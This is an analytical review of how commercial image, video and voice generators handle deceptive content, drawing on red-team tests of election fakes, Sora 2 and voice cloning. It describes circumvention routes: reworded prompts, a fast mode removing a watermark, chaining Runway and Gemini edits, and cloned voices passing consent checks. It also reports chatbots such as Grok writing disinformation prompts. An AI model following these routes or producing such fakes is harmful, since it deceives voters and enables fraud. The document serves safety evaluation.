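Whether a picture deceives depends on facts outside it: whether the scene happened, who is shown, and how somebody will use the picture. A filter may recognise a president, but it won't recognise the user's neighbour or detect whether that neighbour agreed to appear. A filter inside an image product has to judge whether someone will pass the picture off as real, not whether it is synthetic, since the product has just made it. The same file can be a prop for a film or a piece of false evidence, so a filter that examines only the file has to treat both uses alike.

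Making the filter as capable as the model it guards (safety-capability parity) doesn't solve this problem. A more capable filter can notice smaller details and recognise more faces, but it still can't determine from the picture what the user will write in the caption.

Peng and colleagues measured the effect of the missing context by having an automated judge assess each output with and without a summary of the user's harmful intent. For edited pictures, the judge agreed with human experts 93.0% of the time with the summary, but only 79.9% with the picture alone. They attribute the drop to the difficulty of the task rather than to the judge, because many of the edits were small and the human experts also had to guess when they didn't know what the user had asked for.

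When judged with the intent in view, 50.2% of Bagel's edits counted as harmful, compared with 27.1% when judged from the picture alone. Since 45.0% passed both checks, 55.0% failed at least one, and 22.3% failed both (50.2 + 27.1 − 55.0). More than half of the edits that were harmful in context therefore looked acceptable on their own. The requests covered many kinds of harm, and the share could be higher for deception, because deceptive edits need to look ordinary to succeed.

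Giving the output filter the user's request would help when the request reveals the intent, but much less with the customer who asks for an image of a crushed box and doesn't mention a refund.

Even a written rule against deception has to refer to things outside the picture. Lee and colleagues' rules forbid forged documents that someone could use for fraud, but allow clearly labelled examples that teach people about security features. They also forbid pictures of political events that never took place, except obviously fictional ones with a disclaimer. A filter can check for the label or disclaimer, but users can crop it out afterwards, and they can falsely claim an educational purpose.

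Companies can instead block recognisable subjects, such as real politicians, banknotes or passports, without trying to judge intent. Researchers have tested such rules on named products with election content, and have studied how several layers of protection work together on political images. But these rules also block satire and news illustration, and they miss deception involving only ordinary people and objects.

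### Pictures of harmful scenes and pictures of harmful text

Image generators have become better at drawing text, which has opened another gap. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) distinguish "depictive" jailbreaks, which produce a harmful scene, from "inscriptive" ones, which produce a harmless-looking scene containing harmful text. Their example is a photograph of a classroom whiteboard. If the writing on the board explains how to make a dangerous substance, the picture does as much harm as the same instructions in a text file, but a filter that checks for violence or nudity won't flag it.

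Early diffusion models could hardly produce such a picture, because their lettering was distorted or illegible. Ying and colleagues attribute this to the models receiving prompts as tokens, which are often fragments of words, when legible writing requires every stroke to be in the right place. Developers improved the results by training models on easier text before harder text, adding extra training at the end, and giving the generator information about the shapes of letters. Leading generators can now write whole paragraphs.

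This made fake documents practical. A fake photograph of a crowd only has to look roughly right, but a receipt with a misspelled shop name or an illegible total is useless as evidence. Bad lettering used to give forgeries away, which protected people even though no one had designed it as a safeguard.

Ying and colleagues tested seven recent image generators on two collections of harmful requests. Even direct requests produced readable harmful text in 19% to 34% of attempts, depending on the model and the collection. The products' safeguards or technical limits stopped the rest. The collections came from research on language models and cover crimes such as hacking and theft. Only some of the requests involve deception.

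One remedy is an output filter that reads the writing in the picture and passes it to a text classifier. In principle, this lets text safeguards work on that writing, and it should catch the dangerous instructions on the whiteboard, provided the filter can read whatever the generator can write.

A text classifier is much less useful against a forged receipt, because the shop's name, date, list of goods and total are all innocuous text. Depictive and inscriptive jailbreaks both involve content that someone could recognise as harmful by looking or reading carefully enough. A good forgery doesn't, because everything in it would be harmless if it were true, so someone has to check with the shop to expose it.

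An output filter can read every number in an infographic and find them all correct, even when a truncated axis misleads the viewer. To catch this, the filter would have to recognise the misleading design, which even the better models do only with many false alarms.

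## How readily do commercial image generators fabricate evidence?

Filters can't detect from an image alone whether someone will use it to deceive, so companies have written rules for subjects where fakes could be especially harmful, such as elections and politicians. Campaign groups, researchers and journalists have tested image generators on these subjects by asking for fabricated records, including government memos, newspaper front pages and photographs of ballot fraud. Most of the generators made at least some of them, often without a jailbreak. Results varied by company and subject, and changed as companies tightened or relaxed their rules.

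### Tests before the 2024 elections

The campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate published one of the first systematic tests, *Fake Image Factories*, in March 2024. Its researchers wrote 40 prompts about that year's US presidential election. Half asked for pictures of Joe Biden or Donald Trump in compromising situations, and half for pictures that could support claims of election fraud or voter intimidation. The researchers tried each prompt on four image generators, for a total of 160 test runs.

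Each run had two rounds. The researchers first entered the original prompt, a direct request. They then reworded it five times to get past a refusal or obtain a more realistic picture. Three researchers judged the results. A run counted as a safety failure if either round produced an image that matched the request and that at least two of them considered both realistic and likely to mislead.

By this standard, the tools failed in 41% of runs. The table lists the failure rates and the subjects each company's rules restricted at the time.

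| Tool | Voting images | Candidate images | All images | Published rules restricted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Midjourney | 65% | 65% | 65% | Misleading content, election influence |
| Microsoft Image Creator | 75% | 0% | 38% | Misleading content, election influence |
| DreamStudio | 40% | 30% | 35% | Misleading content |
| ChatGPT Plus | 55% | 0% | 28% | Misleading content, election influence, politicians |

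The published rules were a poor guide to what each tool would do. Microsoft had no rule against pictures of politicians, but Image Creator blocked every misleading picture of a candidate. Microsoft and OpenAI both had rules about elections, but their tools still made misleading voting images in more than half of the runs. Recognising a famous name or face is easier than recognising that a picture of a ballot box might support a false claim.

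The 41% figure combines direct requests with jailbreaks, but the Center for Countering Digital Hate separates them for ChatGPT Plus. That product generated only two images in response to direct requests, neither of them realistic. All 11 of its failures, out of 40 runs, came after the researchers reworded the prompts, so its safeguard worked against direct requests but failed against persistent users. DreamStudio rarely refused anything, and its failure rate was fairly low only because many of its pictures contained obvious errors.

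Some of the failures are also debatable. One voting prompt asked for a photograph of hundreds of people queuing to vote, a scene that newspapers routinely print during elections. The report says that the voting images did not appear to violate the companies' policies, although it criticises the companies elsewhere for failing to enforce those policies. However, OpenAI's rules mentioned ballot boxes and protests, so at least some of ChatGPT's images seem to have broken them.

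In January 2024, OpenAI announced that its image generator, DALL-E, would decline requests for pictures of real people, including candidates. In February, it joined Microsoft and other leading AI firms in pledging to detect and counter harmful election content (WHDH, *Top AI photo generators produce misleading election-related images, study finds*). But before that year's European elections, Kayser-Bril reported in *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* that two of the largest providers weren't following safety measures they had recently announced.

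After Midjourney promised to block fake pictures of Biden and Trump, the Center for Countering Digital Hate still obtained them in 50% of cases in a follow-up test, *Midjourney AI produces misleading images of Biden and Trump*. But in August 2024, Midjourney blocked every request for images of the two men from NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. Midjourney may have improved its block between the two tests, or the Center's researchers may have tried harder to get around it.

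For that August test, NewsGuard took 20 prompts from its database of false news stories. Grok, the chatbot offered on the social network X, produced images that could support the false story for 16 of them (80%), Midjourney for 9 (45%) and DALL-E for 2 (10%). With only 20 prompts, these rates are imprecise, and Grok's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. But the gap between Grok and DALL-E is too large to attribute to chance, and it fits how the companies had described their products. X had advertised Grok as a "rebellious" model that would answer questions other systems reject, so its high score probably doesn't reflect a failure of strict safeguards.

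### Public figures become easier to depict

OpenAI loosened its restrictions on images in 2025. That year the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, asked six image and video generators to show 15 well-known people at a protest. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too*, Grok allowed anything, while Sora, OpenAI's video app, was highly restricted. ChatGPT's image generator allowed about half of the people, including JD Vance, Kamala Harris and all the New York mayoral candidates.

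A picture of a politician at a protest isn't necessarily deceptive, so this test measured how companies treat public figures rather than how readily their tools fabricate evidence. It does show that two products from the same company can have quite different limits.

NewsGuard found no comparable limit on depicting living public figures when it tested Google's Nano Banana Pro. The tool usually took only seconds to make photorealistic pictures of invented events. One showed a CNN broadcast announcing that a study had proved vaccines cause autism.

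In February 2026 NewsGuard asked three image generators for photographs of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein with five politicians, including Trump, Benjamin Netanyahu and Emmanuel Macron. The US Department of Justice had just released more than three million documents from the Epstein case. Grok Imagine made "convincing fakes in seconds", according to Ground News' *AI Tools Fabricate Epstein Images 'in Seconds', Study Says*. Real photographs of Epstein with famous people were already in the news, which probably made the fakes more plausible.

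### Chatbots that reject a false claim and tools that illustrate it

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, compared text with images in *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?*, a study run from February to August 2026. Its researchers posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories, drawing on the profiles and social media feeds of real election deniers. They made false claims to six chatbots, such as that voting machines are rigged or that non-citizens vote in large numbers, and kept pressing when a chatbot's reply contradicted them.

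*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that all six chatbots consistently declined to endorse the claims. Lawrence Norden, one of the study's seven authors, had expected them to give in, because chatbots often end up agreeing with insistent users. In an interview with Hendrix for *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (2026), he described replies that praised the user's patriotism and then explained why the claim was wrong.

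The details were less reliable. Half of the answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and a third contained a factual error. Claude, for instance, correctly said that bribing one election worker could not rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) supports the main finding. When researchers included false or misleading election claims in English prompts, six models refuted the claims at high rates, although Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini hedged more often than the others.

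The Brennan Center's researchers then tested whether AI tools would fabricate evidence for the same conspiracy theories. They first asked the major chatbots how to make such content as convincing as possible, and all of them helped. The researchers next asked for a hundred prompts for any image generator, to find out whether somebody could produce fakes in bulk. Most chatbots refused because it would help spread disinformation.

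Grok wrote the prompts, although it warned that some of the results could lead to civil unrest. In one reply, it said that election disinformation wasn't on its list of disallowed activities. Norden thinks this explanation came from Grok's published system prompt, which prohibits activities such as child pornography and help with nuclear weapons. In later runs, Grok still wrote the prompts but no longer gave the explanation.

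Every tool the researchers tested produced convincing false media. The images included a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, a fictitious raid on a voter registration drive, and a federal memo, on official-looking letterhead, reporting millions of ineligible voters. Some tools made the fakes more persuasive by adding government seals or real officials that the researchers had not requested. Most chatbots failed to recognise the fakes as AI-generated, even when the same product had made them.

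Norden says that every tool made "at least a decent number" of deceptive items. This shows that the weakness was widespread, but it doesn't give a success rate for ranking the tools. The researchers designed the prompts to produce convincing pictures, not to get past filters, so most of the prompts seem closer to direct requests than to jailbreaks.

The text and image results are also hard to compare directly, because the researchers set different tasks. They asked the chatbots whether a false claim was true, but asked the image tools to make something that supported it. A chatbot can reject a claim in conversation and still write a persuasive article about it. *AI chatbots will happily create fake news articles* (Sood, 2026) describes an investigation in which leading chatbots wrote convincing fake news, with ChatGPT the easiest to manipulate. In October 2026, OpenAI reported stopping Iranian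 operatives who had used ChatGPT to write copy for almost 100 fabricated news stories.

The request for a hundred prompts may be the most informative part of the study because it was a text task that involved producing something deceptive. Most chatbots refused it when the purpose was obvious, but a finished prompt sent on its own to an image generator usually gives no sign of that purpose.

### Partial refusals and inconsistent modes

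Many of the tools made most of what the researchers asked for but left out the one detail that made the scene incriminating. When the researchers asked Runway, an image and video generator, for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, it drew the scene with ordinary mail instead of ballots. The researchers then uploaded this picture to Gemini and asked it to add the ballots, and it did.

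Ahmed concludes that an outright refusal may sometimes be better than a partial one. A picture that lacks only one detail saves a forger most of the work, and the next tool may treat the remaining edit as trivial. But this example doesn't prove that Runway's approach made things worse. Every tool in the study produced convincing fakes, so if Runway had refused outright, the user could have gone straight to Gemini. Runway also avoided making the false evidence itself. Gemini's failure was probably more serious, because its safeguards had access to the completed picture with the ballots in it.

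Partial refusals also have some value for honest users. A novelist who wants a picture of a thief at a postbox gets something usable and might never notice the substitution. The difficulty for a company is choosing a substitute that makes the picture useless as evidence and is hard to reverse, and swapping one kind of envelope for another does neither.

The researchers also found that ChatGPT's fast version, which answers almost immediately, behaved differently from the slower one, which works through a request before answering. The slower version declined to produce a fake memo from the Department of Homeland Security. It offered one watermarked as fictional and then refused to remove the watermark, whereas the fast version removed it when asked.

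This fully qualifies as a jailbreak, and it required no technical skill. The slower mode may have been stricter because it had time to infer why someone would want an unmarked memo, or because OpenAI had trained the two models differently. Either way, a safeguard in only one mode gives little protection when users can choose the other.

### What changed by October 2026

The Brennan Center repeated its image tests in October, shortly before the US midterm elections. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) found real safety improvements at only one of the companies behind the six image generators they tested. Ahmed's article describes changes at three companies.

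| Company | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Occasionally made realistic fakes; its fast mode removed the watermark from the memo | Drew cartoons in response to election fraud prompts; its slower mode refused the memo outright |
| Google | Put a visible watermark on Gemini's images | Put no visible watermark on them |
| Meta | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made the order, with some garbled text |

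The title of Ahmed and Doyle's article overstates these results. Only Meta's product clearly became more permissive about what it fabricates. Google's change makes a fake more convincing, but Gemini was already producing fakes in the spring. OpenAI's product, which has more than a billion weekly users, became more restrictive. With only one documented change in each direction, the tests don't establish a general trend towards permissiveness. They show that safeguards can disappear within months, so old test results are unreliable evidence of how a current product behaves.

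OpenAI wrote in an October 20 update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT now draws stylised pictures instead of photorealistic ones when someone asks for an image that shows election interference or might discourage people from voting. The aim is to make viewers less likely to mistake an imagined scene for documentary evidence, while leaving room for illustration and social commentary. This approach is sensible because ChatGPT doesn't have to work out why a user wants a picture of ballots in a skip if nobody would take the result for a photograph.

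It works less well for documents, because a user could copy the wording of an obviously fake cartoon memo into a real-looking template. That may be why the slower version of ChatGPT refused to produce the memo at all.

The agreement that AI companies signed at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024 seems to have had little lasting influence. When Norden looked for it, the website that had hosted it seemed to be gone, and Norden knew of no recent reports on whether the companies were keeping to it.

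### Smeared candidates and forged newspapers

OpenAI's October rule covers pictures of election interference and pictures that might discourage voting, but it doesn't mention false pictures of candidates. Eight days after the update, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new image generator produced images conveying false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases.

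OpenAI's safeguards apparently became stricter on images about voting and looser on pictures of candidates. In early 2024, ChatGPT blocked every misleading picture of Biden and Trump but made misleading voting images in 55% of runs, all after the prompts were reworded. In October 2026, it answered prompts about voter fraud with cartoons but made most of the false pictures of candidates that NewsGuard requested. The tests used different prompts and scoring, and most midterm candidates are much less recognisable than Biden and Trump. Still, the reversal fits the changes in OpenAI's rules. In January 2024, OpenAI promised to decline requests for pictures of candidates, and by 2025 it had relaxed its limits on public figures.

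NewsGuard's results for OpenAI rose from 10% in August 2024 to 80% in October 2026. The earlier prompts covered false news stories in general and the later ones concerned midterm candidates, so the increase doesn't measure how much the safeguards weakened. But it does make it hard to argue that OpenAI's image safeguards have steadily improved.

Some chatbots also make fake posts that appear to come from real news outlets. In August 2026 the German newsroom CORRECTIV asked four chatbots for such posts, each with an invented claim. ChatGPT made almost all the posts it was asked for, and its fakes were the most convincing, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Gemini built fake news graphics, only Meta AI refused*. Gemini imitated the *New York Times* and the BBC. Microsoft's Copilot added a visible AI label, and Meta AI refused the false claim.

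German outlets were easier to fake than English-language ones, perhaps because the companies had tested their safeguards mostly on well-known brands in English. Meta AI refused in this test, but two months later the Brennan Center found that it would make a fake executive order. A single test on one kind of forgery therefore can't show that a product is generally safe.

In December, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026) reported that ChatGPT's new image generator readily made fake front pages of real newspapers with false claims about European leaders. CORRECTIV had found similar results four months earlier, so either OpenAI had not tried to fix the problem or its fix had not worked.

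OpenAI's usage policies prohibit election interference and deception about the origin of AI-generated content. Anyone who passed off a generated front page as a real one would presumably break the second rule. These policies govern what people do with a picture, and OpenAI can enforce them by closing accounts after it detects abuse, but they don't necessarily stop the image generator from making the picture. When a company's product can still be used for something the company has banned, critics see a failed safeguard while the company can reply that the user broke the rules, though both may be right.

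### The case for permissive tools

Many people have honest reasons to ask for the pictures in these tests. A filmmaker may need ballot boxes in the wrong places for a film about a stolen election, a satirist may want a president in a prison cell, and a teacher may want a realistic fake memo for a class on checking sources. News organisations use such pictures too. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026), a report on the October tests, carries a picture of an election worker preparing a ballot scanner, captioned as AI-generated. A generator that refused all realistic pictures of election workers would have blocked it.

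Tests that only count fakes don't measure how often a tool refuses legitimate requests. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's 40 prompts included no legitimate requests for comparison, so a tool that refused everything would have received a perfect score. The Center also attributed some Midjourney users' pictures to "bad actors", though one of them, of Trump and Vladimir Putin playing golf, could just as well have been a joke.

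However, a joke can pass for evidence when people share it without its context. The Center traced an AI-generated picture of Trump at a cookout to a parody account, where it seems to have first appeared. The account disclosed that it was a parody only in its profile. Other people then posted the picture, and copies without a fact-check received up to 369,500 views. Its creator may not have meant to deceive anyone, and checking their intentions wouldn't have helped.

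Someone making a fake memo by hand has to find the right seal, match the letterhead and know which official would have signed it. In the Brennan Center's tests, AI tools sometimes supplied such details in seconds, even when the prompt didn't request them. Defenders of permissive tools can fairly object to treating every fake as something only AI could produce, since forgers managed for decades with ordinary editing software.

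Honest uses differ in how much realism they need. Satire usually still works as a cartoon, and a film prop can carry the name of an invented agency or newspaper. Teaching people to spot fakes is harder to accommodate because it requires realistic images without large watermarks, but a teacher could use a fake that fact-checkers have already exposed. Few honest users need a realistic, unmarked document that carries a real institution's name and a false claim about a real person. A company could refuse requests for such documents with fairly little inconvenience to other users, but ChatGPT was still fulfilling them in December 2026.

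## How well guarded are video and voice generators?

Video and voice generators did badly in most published tests of whether they would help someone deceive. In October 2025, OpenAI's Sora 2 made realistic videos for 16 of 20 false news claims. Most of the voice-cloning products that researchers tested in 2024 and 2025 copied a person's voice without proof of consent. OpenAI has since decided to close Sora. A 2026 retest of one voice product found little real improvement.

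### What time adds to the safety problem

A video can show a false event even if every frame looks like an ordinary photograph. For example, a clip might show an election official picking up a stack of ballots, leaving the room and returning empty-handed. No single frame shows wrongdoing, but many viewers will conclude that the official got rid of votes.

Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TrajShield*, express this difference mathematically. For a video V with frames v₁ to v_T, a filter that judges each frame separately calculates

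R_stat(V) = max S_stat(v_t), over all t from 1 to T

where S_stat is 1 if a frame breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't, so one bad frame is enough to fail the video. A filter that looks for harmful sequences calculates

R_dyn(V) = max S_dyn(v_t₁, …, v_t₂), over all t₁ ≤ t₂

which applies a different test, S_dyn, to every unbroken run of frames. That takes far more checks. One model in the video benchmark *SafeGen-Bench* produced clips of 98 frames, lasting about five and a half seconds. Such a clip contains 4,851 runs of frames (98 × 99 ÷ 2). A practical filter would instead look at a sample of frames in order, and it could miss a brief detail that changes the meaning of the scene.

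Output filters also act only after the company has paid to generate the video. Prompt filters are cheaper, but they can't check what the generator will add. Zou and colleagues give the example of a prompt for two men arguing in a car park. The prompt contains nothing violent, but the generator may turn the argument into a fight because that is a plausible next step. The researchers call this "temporally emergent risk", and their proposed defence predicts how a scene will develop before the video is generated.

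They mainly concern violent and explicit material that the user may not have asked for. But someone who wants a fake usually has the false event in mind from the start, and can describe it as a series of innocent actions.

### Benchmark results for deceptive video

T2VSafetyBench, a 2024 benchmark, tested video generators with text prompts alone. SafeGen-Bench, published in June 2026, adds a starting picture to the prompt, which many products accept. It therefore tests inputs that are harmless separately but harmful together, such as a picture of two presidential candidates and an instruction to make them hug.

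The researchers assembled 392 pairs of pictures and prompts in ten categories. GPT-4o scored how unsafe each video was from a selection of its frames, and another model scored how well the video followed the prompt. The table shows the two categories closest to deception. Higher "unsafe" scores mean less safe videos, and higher "quality" scores mean better videos.

| Model | Misinformation: unsafe | Misinformation: quality | Celebrities and politics: unsafe | Celebrities and politics: quality |
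|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CogVideoX (open) | 30.6 | 53.8 | 51.1 | 77.0 |
| Open-Sora-Plan (open) | 20.6 | 51.3 | 22.4 | 59.1 |
| I2VGen-XL (open) | 9.2 | 35.0 | 27.4 | 52.8 |
| Kling 1.0 (commercial) | 23.2 | 52.9 | 21.2 | 62.6 |
| Runway Gen-3 Turbo (commercial) | 1.0 | 27.7 | 10.3 | 25.1 |

Commercial models were safer on average across all ten categories, as the researchers conclude, but on misinformation, Kling scored worse than two of the three open models. Runway's model had the best safety scores and the worst quality scores, so it may have seemed safe partly because it couldn't make what the prompt described. These models were about two years old when the benchmark came out.

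Most models scored lower on misinformation than on the benchmark as a whole, but this may not mean they resisted it. One of the misinformation videos shows a phone smoking and exploding. The video is misleading only if somebody presents it as a real fault in a real product, and a judge can't tell from the frames whether it is being presented that way.

The researchers also tested whether Llama Guard, a model that screens text, would stop the prompts. It caught 35% of the prompts about self-harm but none of those about misinformation. They then disguised the prompts with two jailbreak methods. Detection of the self-harm prompts fell to 9% with one method and 13% with the other.

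Disguising the prompts lowered video quality in 10 of 12 comparisons across three open models, two categories and two methods. CogVideoX's quality score on misinformation fell from 53.8 to 21.3 with one method and 28.8 with the other, and its unsafety score fell too. For misinformation, a direct request was therefore usually the better attack, since the filter let it through anyway and the generator could interpret it. Newer generators probably handle disguised prompts better, which would make jailbreaks more useful where a filter does exist.

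### False news on Sora 2

Sora 2 was a free app that turned a short description into a ten-second video. Rubinson and Chomnalez (*OpenAI's Sora*, 2025) tested it for NewsGuard two weeks after its release, using 20 false claims that had recently spread online. They entered each claim as a plain statement. If Sora refused, they reworded the prompt up to twice.

Sora made videos for 11 of the 20 claims on the first attempt and for five more after rewording. The 80% failure rate that NewsGuard reported therefore includes five jailbreaks, and direct requests alone succeeded 55% of the time. Both figures are imprecise because the sample is small, and the true rate for direct requests could plausibly be between about 34% and 74%.

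Most of the videos looked like news broadcasts, with an anchor reading out the false claim. Others showed the invented event, such as a Moldovan election official destroying ballots. Five of the claims came from Russian influence operations, and Sora made videos of all five. It refused four of the 20 claims every time, including two about medicines and vaccines, but Rubinson and Chomnalez found no clear reason why it refused these and not others.

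The test excluded six claims about named public officials because OpenAI said that Sora would not depict public figures without their consent, so it skipped the subject on which Sora was probably strictest. In separate attempts, Sora blocked prompts that named Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, but on October 10 it produced a lookalike when the prompt described him by his role. The same prompt failed on October 15 and 16, and similar attempts to depict Donald Trump and Elon Musk also failed. OpenAI may have blocked this workaround within days.

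Sora's rules on public figures did not stop videos of invented officials, ordinary citizens or company spokespeople. In one video, a fake Coca-Cola spokesperson announced that the company would no longer sponsor the Super Bowl, although Coca-Cola is not a sponsor. Misinformation researchers also made videos of bomb scares and mass shootings, and told the *Guardian* that Sora's safeguards were effectively "not real", according to RMIT's *The Repost #07* (2025).

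OpenAI pointed to the moving watermark on each video and the signed record attached to the file. A free online tool removed the watermark in about four minutes, leaving a slight blur.

In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would discontinue Sora. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), the company wanted to concentrate its staff and computing power elsewhere, so the decision doesn't seem to have been a response to misuse. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, a DeepLearning.AI article, gave closing dates of April 26 for the app and website and September 24 for the API, which other companies' software used to access the model. NewsGuard's results are now mainly useful as an example of how a major company's safeguards worked at launch.

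### Refusing to speak certain words

Voice products can have two kinds of safeguard. One blocks certain words in any voice, and the other blocks copying a person's voice without consent, even to say something harmless.

Conventional speech generators read out any text they receive. Some newer systems use large models that handle both language and sound and have learned to refuse harmful requests. In *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial systems of this kind with three collections of harmful text, including hate speech and harassment, in two languages. Without a jailbreak, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini-audio refused more than 80% of the sentences in one hate speech collection.

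The researchers then tried five jailbreak methods. For each of the five systems, at least one method got it to speak all of the hate speech prompts. This 100% rate comes from the most successful method for each system, so it shows what a persistent attacker could achieve rather than how often a typical attempt would work. Checking the text that a system produced alongside its audio would have caught 57% to 93% of the attacks.

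These results are only loosely relevant to deception, because hate speech is recognisable from its words. A caller who tells a grandparent there has been an accident and asks for money may use no offensive language, and is convincing because of the voice.

A company could still block phrases that are common in scams, as Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, recommends. But the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) alleges that the voice product Speechify had no such filter. The federation's testers entered scripts based on known scams, including a call about an unpaid parcel fee and one from a relative under arrest, and Speechify read them all out. Blocking these scripts would also affect screenwriters and fraud-prevention teachers, but probably few other customers.

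Even a filter that recognises a dangerous message may not block it every time. In tests for the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024), Invideo AI, a tool that makes narrated videos, initially blocked a false warning about bombs at polling stations for only two of the eight politicians tested, and it accepted the same prompt when the researchers entered it again. From a one-sentence prompt, it also wrote and produced a minute-long video in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged people not to vote. A filter that checked only the prompt would have missed most of that speech.

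### Preventing imitation without consent

The Center for Countering Digital Hate tested six popular voice-cloning tools in 2024. It tried to make each tool generate five false statements in the voice of each of eight politicians from the US, the UK and the EU. The statements included confessions of election fraud and calls not to vote. A test counted as a failure if the tool produced a convincing clip in a recognisable voice. The tools failed 193 of 240 tests, or 80%.

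| Tool | Main barrier | Convincing fakes | Unconvincing clips | Blocked |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Speechify | None that stopped a clone | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| PlayHT | None that stopped a clone | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Invideo AI | Recorded statement | 38 | 2 | 0 |
| Descript | Recorded statement | 34 | 6 | 0 |
| Veed | Recorded statement | 27 | 13 | 0 |
| ElevenLabs | Blocks certain politicians' voices | 14 | 1 | 25 |

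The percentages are less precise than they would be with 240 independent tests. A tool that has cloned a politician's voice can usually speak all five statements in it, so the results depend mostly on 48 combinations of tool and politician.

ElevenLabs blocked all 25 clips of the five American and British politicians but produced 14 convincing clips out of 15 for the three EU politicians. A blocklist of voices can evidently work well, but it protects only the people on it.

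Descript, Invideo AI and Veed asked for a recording of the speaker reading a set statement. This is a stronger consent check than a tick box, which records only the user's promise. In principle, the product can check that the recording contains the right words and that the voice matches the sample to be cloned. Somebody who has only an old interview with a politician can't pass, because the politician never read the statement.

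A cloned voice can read out whatever consent statement a product requires. The researchers generated these recordings with another cloning tool, and the three products accepted them. The safeguards failed in 99 of the 120 tests on these products. The other 21 tests produced unconvincing clips, and none of the 120 ended in a lasting block. A consent check that accepts uploaded recordings therefore depends partly on the safeguards of competing products.

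Requiring a live recording should help, but only if the product can tell a person from a loudspeaker. NBC Miami reported that Consumer Reports got past Resemble AI's requirement by playing a recording from a computer. The NBC Miami report described only Descript's check as somewhat effective, yet that check had failed 34 of 40 tests the year before, when researchers used a second cloning tool. These results can both be right, since such a check may stop a casual user but not someone willing to take an extra step.

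Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, published in March 2025, tested six products using publicly available audio of a Consumer Reports employee. In *Statement of Justin Brookman*, Brookman (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that the researchers had easily cloned the employee's voice with four of them: ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. Users of those four only had to tick a box or make a similar promise.

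ElevenLabs did best in the test with politicians but was among the four that failed to protect an ordinary person. A list of famous voices doesn't protect a family from a clone of their grandchild's voice, made from a few videos the grandchild posted online. Consent checks are more relevant for them, but most of the products had no technical check. Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone's Voice Without Consent* had described the same problem in 2024. Lovo's terms, for example, required written consent from the speaker, but the company didn't seem to verify it.

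Four of the six products also let people open an account and clone a voice with only a name, an email address or both. Consumer Reports wants companies to collect credit card details too, so that investigators can trace a fraudulent recording to a customer. That might deter people who don't want to be identified, but it wouldn't block the recording itself.

### A check that didn't check

In 2025, Consumer Reports found that Speechify relied on the user's own promise. By July 2026, the Consumer Federation of America found that Speechify also asked users to read a script aloud. However, it accepted a recording the federation's testers played that didn't match the script, and users could skip the reading by uploading a file.

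The testers cloned the voices of Biden and a private individual, then used the Biden clone to repeat the message from a real January 2024 robocall that told New Hampshire voters to stay at home. Speechify's terms prohibited deceptive clones made without consent, but its website advertised the ability to "clone anyone's voice in seconds".

These are allegations in a complaint that the Consumer Federation of America (2026) says it filed with the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general. The complaint gives no number of attempts, and its purpose is to persuade regulators to act. But a regulator could easily confirm whether a script check accepts the wrong words.

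ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and Veed also received questions from US Senator Maggie Hassan in April 2026, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026). In the letter to ElevenLabs, released by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), Hassan asked whether users must record the speaker live and how often the company's system stops attempts to clone "no-go voices", ElevenLabs' term for protected public figures. The companies' records could show how often such attempts are stopped much better than a few hundred outside tests, because they cover what customers actually try to do. They would still leave out any clones the companies failed to notice.

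### When nobody needs a jailbreak

Someone who falsely ticks a consent box lies to the company but doesn't get past a technical safeguard, so by the definition used here, that is malicious prompting by direct request. The 80 successful fakes from Speechify and PlayHT therefore show that a barrier was missing, as do the 11 videos that Sora made on the first attempt. The Center for Countering Digital Hate called its way around the recorded statement "jailbreaking". That method did defeat a safeguard, although with a false recording rather than a cleverly worded prompt.

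People can also avoid a company's safeguards by running an open-weight model on their own computer. Chen and colleagues name the speech models IndexTTS and CosyVoice as examples. Consent boxes, lists of protected voices and account checks are part of a hosted service, so they don't automatically come with a downloaded model. People can run video models this way too. In SafeGen-Bench, the researchers ran CogVideoX and I2VGen-XL with standard open-source software, whereas the commercial models' own filters rejected some requests.

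Safeguards on hosted products still matter. In most of the cases that Brookman described to the Senate, scammers used commercial tools, many of them free or very cheap, instead of building their own. The people behind the New Hampshire robocall used ElevenLabs. Known cases may overrepresent hosted products, because investigators can trace a recording with the company's help, which they don't have when a scammer runs a downloaded model. Even so, scammers have an obvious reason to prefer a website that clones a voice from a short clip, since they don't have to install anything.

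Better consent checks would probably deter some of these people, while others would switch to open-weight models. More may switch as the software gets easier to use. A 2025 study by the security company NCC Group, cited in Hassan's letter, found that real-time voice cloning was already accessible to people with "limited technical and financial means".

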